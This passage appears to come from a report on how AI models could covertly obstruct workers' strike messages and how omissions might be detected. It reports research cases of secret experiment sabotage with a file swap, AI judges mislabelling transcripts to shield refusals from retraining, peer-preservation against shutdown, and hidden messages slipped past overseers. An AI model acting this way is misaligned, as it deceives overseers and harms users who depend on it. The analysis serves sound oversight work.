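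WeChat blocked some messages only when they combined certain words. A group message that mentioned the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, a student and democracy movements did not arrive, although each term got through alone. Someone who tested single words would have missed the block. WeChat also blocked more keywords in group chats than in private ones, and Citizen Lab suggests that this was because group messages reach more people. Organisers depend on group messages to create common knowledge.

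The method has limits. WeChat's filter ran on the company's servers, so the researchers could find only the blocked words they thought to try. The rules also changed. When the researchers repeated the private-chat test in August, with a foreign account at one end, every keyword got through. Citizen Lab later used a similar design for messages about the coronavirus. According to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat reportedly censors messages about coronavirus even when they're true*, one Canadian account sent words from news stories, and the researchers looked for messages that reached a second Canadian account but not a Chinese one. Delivery to the second Canadian account showed that the message had not merely failed to send.

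An assistant that summarises messages is harder to catch than a keyword filter, because even an honest assistant leaves some messages out. One missing message proves nothing, so the workers would have to compare rates. Suppose the assistant normally omits 2 per cent of messages but omits 4 per cent of those about the stoppage. The number of messages of each kind they would have to check is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

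where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that does not exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, n is about 1,140. The workers would expect to find about 23 ordinary messages missing and about 46 messages about the stoppage.

For the hundred data-centre workers, this means each person checking 11 or 12 messages of each kind against their full inbox. The ten thousand technicians would need only one strike notice and one ordinary notice, if about one in nine of them checked whether both had appeared in their summaries. But the formula assumes that omissions are independent. If the assistant dropped the strike notice for everyone because of its wording, a thousand reports would provide little more evidence than one.

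Heavier obstruction is much easier to detect. If the assistant omitted 10 per cent of messages about the stoppage, about 135 messages of each kind would be enough to detect it. No statistical test would detect an assistant that withheld one message from one well-chosen worker, because ordinary errors already lose two messages in every hundred.

Pooling far more records can reveal rare behaviour. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, analysed 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems. It found 698 cases in which a system went against its user's intentions or acted deceptively or covertly, about one for every 260 transcripts. Such a search could easily miss a message that an assistant never mentioned, since the transcript might contain no sign of it.

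### What outsiders find

In July 2025, users found within about two days of Grok 4's release that the assistant favoured the opinions of Elon Musk, whose company xAI made it. It often looked up what Musk thought before it answered a controversial question. The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about Israel and Palestine concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the same behaviour with a question about colonising Mars.

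Grok displayed its reasoning, so people quickly discovered that it was searching for Musk's views. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. The displayed steps included a search of Musk's posts, and Grok then answered "Israel". Without those steps, the answer would have looked like any other opinion. Repeating the question would not have settled whether Grok was following Musk either, because another user's Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

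Willison read Grok's standing instructions, found nothing in them about Musk, and concluded that the behaviour was probably unintended. Grok had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and may have used his views as a guide for its answers. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. An assistant can therefore come to favour its owner without anyone telling it to. But the case is weak evidence about hidden obstruction, since Grok did not conceal what it was doing and no messages went missing.

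Deliberately hidden preferences are harder to find. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that outside testing has failed to detect some secret loyalties trained into models.

### When a model recognises a test

If auditors ask an assistant to help organise a strike against its own developer, it might recognise the request as a test. Its willingness to help would then be much weaker evidence of how it treats real users.

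Suppose that one assistant in ten would obstruct a real strike, and that the others pass a test for such obstruction 99 per cent of the time. If an obstructive assistant passes only 30 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that an assistant is obstructive from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. If it recognises the test and behaves well, passing 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but with any test, a pass is informative only if an obstructive assistant would probably have failed.

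The best recent evidence on whether AI models behave differently when they suspect a test is ambiguous. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents in simulated workplaces and searched for scenarios in which they would misbehave. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment and been overruled. In that role, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 of the 20 runs it wrote that the situation might be a test, which it did more often than any other model. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so there was no sign that suspecting a test improved its behaviour, but 20 runs are too few to show much.

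Bad results can also be less informative when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it might do things in an exercise that it would not do to real colleagues. Lynch and colleagues warn that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so looking only at runs that never mention a test does not solve the problem.

Researchers testing WeChat's filter did not face this problem, because it checked their messages for keywords in the same way as anyone else's. Workers who compare their own inboxes also largely avoid it, since their messages are real. Auditors can make their tests more realistic by using ordinary accounts in the finished product over several weeks and scattering the strike messages among hundreds of routine ones.

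### What the developer can see

The developer can examine real conversations without staging any. But there are far too many for its staff to read, so it would need a program to flag the suspicious ones. If obstruction is rare, even a fairly accurate program will flag mostly innocent conversations.

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is obstructed, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of those but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are obstructed and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are right is

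90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

Staff who investigated these alarms would find an innocent conversation behind more than 98 in every 100, and they might soon stop looking carefully. If a second detector, equally accurate and fully independent, checked the alarms, about 331 would remain, of which 81, or 24 per cent, would be real. Two detectors built on the same model would probably share many of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

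The alarms can still be useful in aggregate. If the detector flagged 5 per cent of all conversations but 9 per cent of those about strikes, the developer would have reason to investigate. The cause might be harmless, for example if talk of secrecy and deadlines triggers the detector.

With thousands of alarms for every 100,000 conversations, a developer would probably have another AI model sort them. Lynch and colleagues found a reason for caution about this when they tested AI models as judges. They gave the models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction because it objected either to distressing other AI systems or to helping with political surveillance. The models had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

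In one version, the judges were told that the developer would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to train future models out of this behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 74.4 per cent of the time. In another version, the developer would use the transcripts labelled compliant instead, so a correct label would no longer help train the refusals away. The error rates fell to 16.7 and 3.3 per cent. The transcripts were the same in both versions, so the stated use of the labels had changed the judges' answers. In some cases a judge identified the correct label in its written reasoning, explained what would follow from it, and then returned the wrong one.

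Two changes to the task helped. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7 per cent, but the model then mostly returned neither label. When the researchers added an official option to decline, the Claude judges mostly took it, but they still gave the wrong label in 4.4 to 26.7 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Removing the sentence about training on its own helped less, and Mythos Preview still mislabelled 27.8 per cent of the transcripts.

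Models from four other developers gave the wrong label between 1.1 and 14.4 per cent of the time in the first version. That does not show that they are more reliable, because the researchers chose subjects on which Claude models tend to have strong views. The judges were protecting refusals that many people would approve of, not hiding the obstruction of users. But a developer that uses a model to look for obstruction would have the same problem if the model judged the obstruction to be justified. People would need to check a random sample of its labels, including those for conversations it had cleared.

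### Ways to make obstruction visible

There is a reasonable case that these problems are manageable. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a secret loyalty gives defenders something definite to look for, because it has to favour a particular person or organisation. An auditor can ask the assistant for help with strikes at twenty similar companies and see whether it treats one differently. This comparison is less useful against a misaligned AI, which may favour nobody in particular.

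Before releasing a model, a developer can also search the training data for examples that favour one executive or treat strikes as dangerous. Outsiders usually cannot, because they do not have the data. The search works best against a loyalty that someone deliberately trained into the model, because there may be no such examples if the model developed a goal by accident.

Workers could also give the same inbox to two assistants that run on different models, and read the original of any message that only one summary mentions. The company behind the second assistant would then see their messages too.

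Receipts are a more direct check on delivery. A messaging service can confirm that a message reached the recipient's account, but the receipt will look normal even if the recipient's assistant opened the message and never showed it to him. Numbering the messages partly solves this, because a worker who receives the second and fourth notices about the stoppage knows that there was a third. To detect altered wording, the sender can ask each recipient to repeat the date back by phone. These checks require no new technology, and they can catch a single missing message, which statistics cannot.

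Finally, the assistant's software could log every message the assistant received and every message it showed. The log has to come from a part of the system that the model cannot change. In the sabotaged experiment, Gemini replaced the file that the program was meant to load with one full of zeros. The program still ran normally, and its own records showed success. Gemini admitted the swap only when the project lead asked specifically whether anything had been changed. Logs also create a risk, since a hostile employer would want a list of messages about a strike. Keeping the log on the worker's own device would reduce that risk.

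These measures work much better for messages than for search. The workers know which messages they sent, so they know what should have arrived, but nobody has a complete list of the forums an assistant should have found.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Most auditors cannot access training data, internal logs or the company's own tests. Until recently, they mainly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough: serious risks may arise while only the company's staff are using a model, many risks depend on the company's procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being evaluated. Apollo is paid to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the simulations independently support the third reason.

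The older arrangement also limited what auditors could publish. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools.

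The first results of such access came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already passed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Assessors inside a company can therefore disagree with it publicly, although readers have to take much of the evidence on trust.

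OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each for a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and manipulation. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under and what it could not examine.

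Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reaches the same view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He also welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

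Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or staff, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

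So far the assessors have concentrated on whether models are deceptive or escape their developers' control, and on how quickly AI is accelerating AI research. People with access to the training data and logs would also be well placed to study whether an assistant withholds its users' messages, which is a separate question. They would probably be more useful for detecting obstruction by a misaligned AI than obstruction by the company. A developer has its own reasons to want a disloyal model found. But if its executives had ordered the obstruction, the company would still decide how much the assessors could see and which findings to redact.

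## Whether rival assistants would act together

Suppose a hundred data-centre workers are organising a strike and use assistants from four companies. A misaligned model from one company would handle only its own users' conversations. To stop the strike reliably, it would need the other companies' assistants to act as if one system controlled them all.

Rival assistants could act together in three ways. They may run on the same model or depend on the same supplier. Their developers may have trained them so similarly that they make the same mistakes. Or they may cooperate deliberately.

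### One model under several names

Almost all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on three model families. Some of the workers' four assistants may therefore share a model and any hidden tendency it has.

Customers cannot always find out which products share a model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible case, found by comparing models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer both got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong, and on 99.87 per cent of those they chose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Two Meta models, one apparently built on the other, matched 97 per cent of the time. Outsiders can use such matches to look for a common origin that neither company has announced, though a match does not prove one.

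### The same wrong answers

Separately built models can also make the same mistakes, and Kim and colleagues mainly set out to measure how often they do. In one dataset, 71 models had each answered 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when their developers and designs differed, so the assistants that people most want to use may be the least independent of one another.

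In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found more agreement among 38 models on ten benchmarks than chance would explain. Some questions have a tempting wrong answer that almost any model would choose, so they used other models' answers to estimate how often two models should match by chance on each question.

They then tested what predicts shared failure by compressing pairs of models' answers to unrelated, open-ended questions. Two texts that share patterns shrink more when compressed together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure was 0.167 for the pairs with the most patterns in common and 0.086 for those with the fewest. Similarity in meaning alone made almost no difference.

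The best-known claim that models are alike comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). In *Artificial Hivemind*, they collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and found average similarities of 71 to 82 per cent between different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the comparison was too easy, because its baseline was answers to unrelated requests. Answers to the same request often scored as highly similar even when they expressed different ideas. The pairs from *Artificial Hivemind* still scored as highly similar two to three times as often, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Even if models do write alike, rival assistants would not necessarily lose the same message.

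Forecasts and judgements are closer to what a worker might ask an assistant for. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. When leading models judged which of two answers was better, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies, about the same as between Google's own models.

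Suppose a worker asks three assistants whether her summary has left anything out. By a standard rule, n opinions whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three reassurances are then worth 1.6 at a correlation of 0.42, and 1.2 at 0.77.

The results vary widely by task, however. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models' answers deviated on 62 tasks. Several models' deviations had a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's was only 0.12, compared with 0.74 on the forecasting questions. None of these experiments tested whether assistants leave the same messages out of a summary.

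Comparing assistants two at a time could also miss the worst case, where all of them fail together. Suppose three assistants each lose half of all notices, and any two lose the same notice a quarter of the time, as they would if they failed independently. Out of every four notices, each pair might lose a different one, and all three assistants deliver the fourth. Or each assistant might lose a different notice alone, and all three lose the fourth. Both patterns give the same figures for every pair, but only the second includes notices that nobody receives.

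*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and gives a measured example. All 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a shared failure rate of 2.3 per cent. Forwarding a notice is much easier than solving a hard mathematics problem, so the measured rate is weak evidence about assistants.

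### When every assistant overlooks the same people

Assistants that make similar mistakes would obstruct coordination much less than assistants that share a purpose. If every assistant gives low priority to short, misspelt messages, a worker writing to colleagues about a strike can rewrite hers and get through. Assistants working to stop the strike would look for the rewritten version too, and would concentrate on the people closest to joining. Shared mistakes also affect everyday messages, such as lunch plans, so people can discover them when little is at stake.

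A mistake repeated consistently can exclude the same people everywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about four million applications to 156 employers, all of which used one company's screening algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4 per cent every time, more than chance would produce. In a simulation in which everyone applied for every position, each applicant passed at least one model, so these people were not unsuitable for everything. Applicants would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

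Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each picked at random among 20 models from five companies and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose applicants independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When the employers used the models, around 20 per cent got none, though some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job.

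Suppose the twenty night-shift workers at the data centre write in a second language, and all four companies' assistants misjudge how urgent their messages are. Colleagues would not see the messages even if they switched assistants. The strike could lose a fifth of its support, or stall if the first people willing to walk out are on that shift.

More varied assistants would not necessarily mean fewer neglected messages, because some message always comes last in an inbox. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) explains that the philosopher Kathleen Creel's objection to shared algorithms depends on a practical alternative that reduces exclusion instead of moving it to other people. Organisers would still benefit if different assistants neglected different messages, because a colleague who saw the night shift's message could pass it on.

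### Cooperation between rival systems

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of AI agents can go wrong:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Two workers' agents both try to fix the hour of the stoppage, but settle on different hours.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate although all could gain. Each agent holds back its user's pledge until the others have pledged, so nobody does.
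- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when people do not want them to. Rival companies' assistants all bury the strike notice.

Only collusion resembles having a single controller, but the other two could also ruin the strike, much as separate agents interfered with one another in *Worse Together*. The other two could also hamper misaligned assistants. If two systems were both trying to prevent the strike, they might fail because one forwarded the notice that the other had hidden.

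Competitors can collude without communicating. Hammond and colleagues describe German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 per cent across all markets with any competition. The algorithms probably learned not to undercut one another, because they could see their rivals' prices and higher prices were more profitable. Both conditions are missing when assistants obstruct a strike, since no assistant can see what a rival left out of a summary, and leaving out a strike notice brings it no obvious benefit.

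Assistants that communicate with one another could hide it. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time in passing a secret message to another model inside ordinary text without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 per cent of the time, and success rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, and protocols such as Agent2Agent let them exchange ordinary text that could contain hidden messages. But the assistants would also have to trust one another, and an investigator could pose as a willing assistant and ask about the plan.

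Very similar systems might act together without communicating. An agent that expects its counterpart to reason exactly as it does may conclude that if it cooperates, the other will too. Some decision theorists defend this reasoning. If rival systems used it, their similarity would be more dangerous than if it only led them to make the same mistakes. But each system would have to reason this way and know that the other is similar, and matching answers on an exam don't show that either condition is met.

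In 2026, researchers reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that, in tests, some models acted to protect other models from shutdown. According to Rogelberg, they thought this might reflect a general reluctance to harm others or "something resembling AI solidarity". A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, supports the first explanation, because the four models it compared protected human employees from dismissal about as much as they protected AI systems from shutdown. Neither study shows whether assistants in competing products, with no shared task or history, would help one another against their users.

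Agents can organise without permission. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had set to work independently used a secret message board to organise. However, these agents all belonged to one company.

### Why rivals might expose one another

A company that caught a competitor's assistant burying messages could win over the competitor's users. It could collect the evidence fairly cheaply, with the same kind of test accounts that outside auditors use. Large companies already make such accusations, as Amazon did against Meta's Muse.

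This incentive is weaker when the competitor's own assistant makes the same mistake, because publicising the mistake would invite people to test that assistant too. It is also weaker between business partners. Apple, for example, would damage its own product by announcing that Gemini was disloyal, because its new models are based on Gemini.

Deliberate obstruction is less likely to spread than a shared mistake. Each company trains its models separately and gives them its own instructions, so there is no reason to expect a loyalty trained into one company's model to appear in another's. Shared mistakes also become rarer if people choose assistants that differ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight ones. A union looking for a second assistant would do better to consult such measurements than to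 pick another famous brand, although the less similar model may be less accurate.

### One honest assistant among a hundred workers

If assistants vary enough, at least one will probably be honest. Optimists argue that one is enough, because it can tell its users what the others are hiding.

Rival assistants may make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The answer that most models gave was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, because the models that erred usually chose the same wrong option. Chen tried programs that choose which model to trust on each question, but they captured almost none of the possible gain.

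A missing message is easier to check than a point of law, because the worker can phone the sender. The warning still has to reach her colleagues. Take the group in which ten workers walk out unprompted and the other ninety have thresholds from 1 to 90. Suppose that a share q of the ninety, spread evenly, know the true number of strikers and believe it, while the rest think nobody has moved. If x workers are out, then up to x = 90,

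x = 10 + qx, so x = 10 ÷ (1 − q)

Now let nine of the ninety use the honest assistant.

| What the nine users do | Share who know and believe the count | Workers who walk out |
|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 10% | about 11 |
| Reach half of the other 81, who all believe them | 55% | about 22 |
| Reach all of the other 81, half of whom believe them | 55% | about 22 |
| Reach all of the other 81, nine in ten of whom believe them | 91% | about 92 |

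An honest assistant might add very few strikers if its users have little contact with other workers, for example because it is popular only among the engineers on one floor. It might also add very few if colleagues don't believe its users' warning, either because those users already have a reputation for raising false alarms or because the colleagues' own assistants tell them that nothing is missing.

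In the evenly spread group, where only one worker walks out unprompted, the honest assistant is even more fragile. It has to reach the worker with threshold 1, and if nine of the other 99 workers use it, there is a one in eleven chance that she is among them.

The calculation assumes that workers learn the count only through assistants or from the nine users. At a single data centre, they can also check by looking out of the window at the gate. One of the nine could also call everyone to the canteen, read out the missing notice and ask its sender to stand up. Technicians spread across forty sites can't check the count by looking, and a user of the honest assistant at one site may know nobody at the other thirty-nine.
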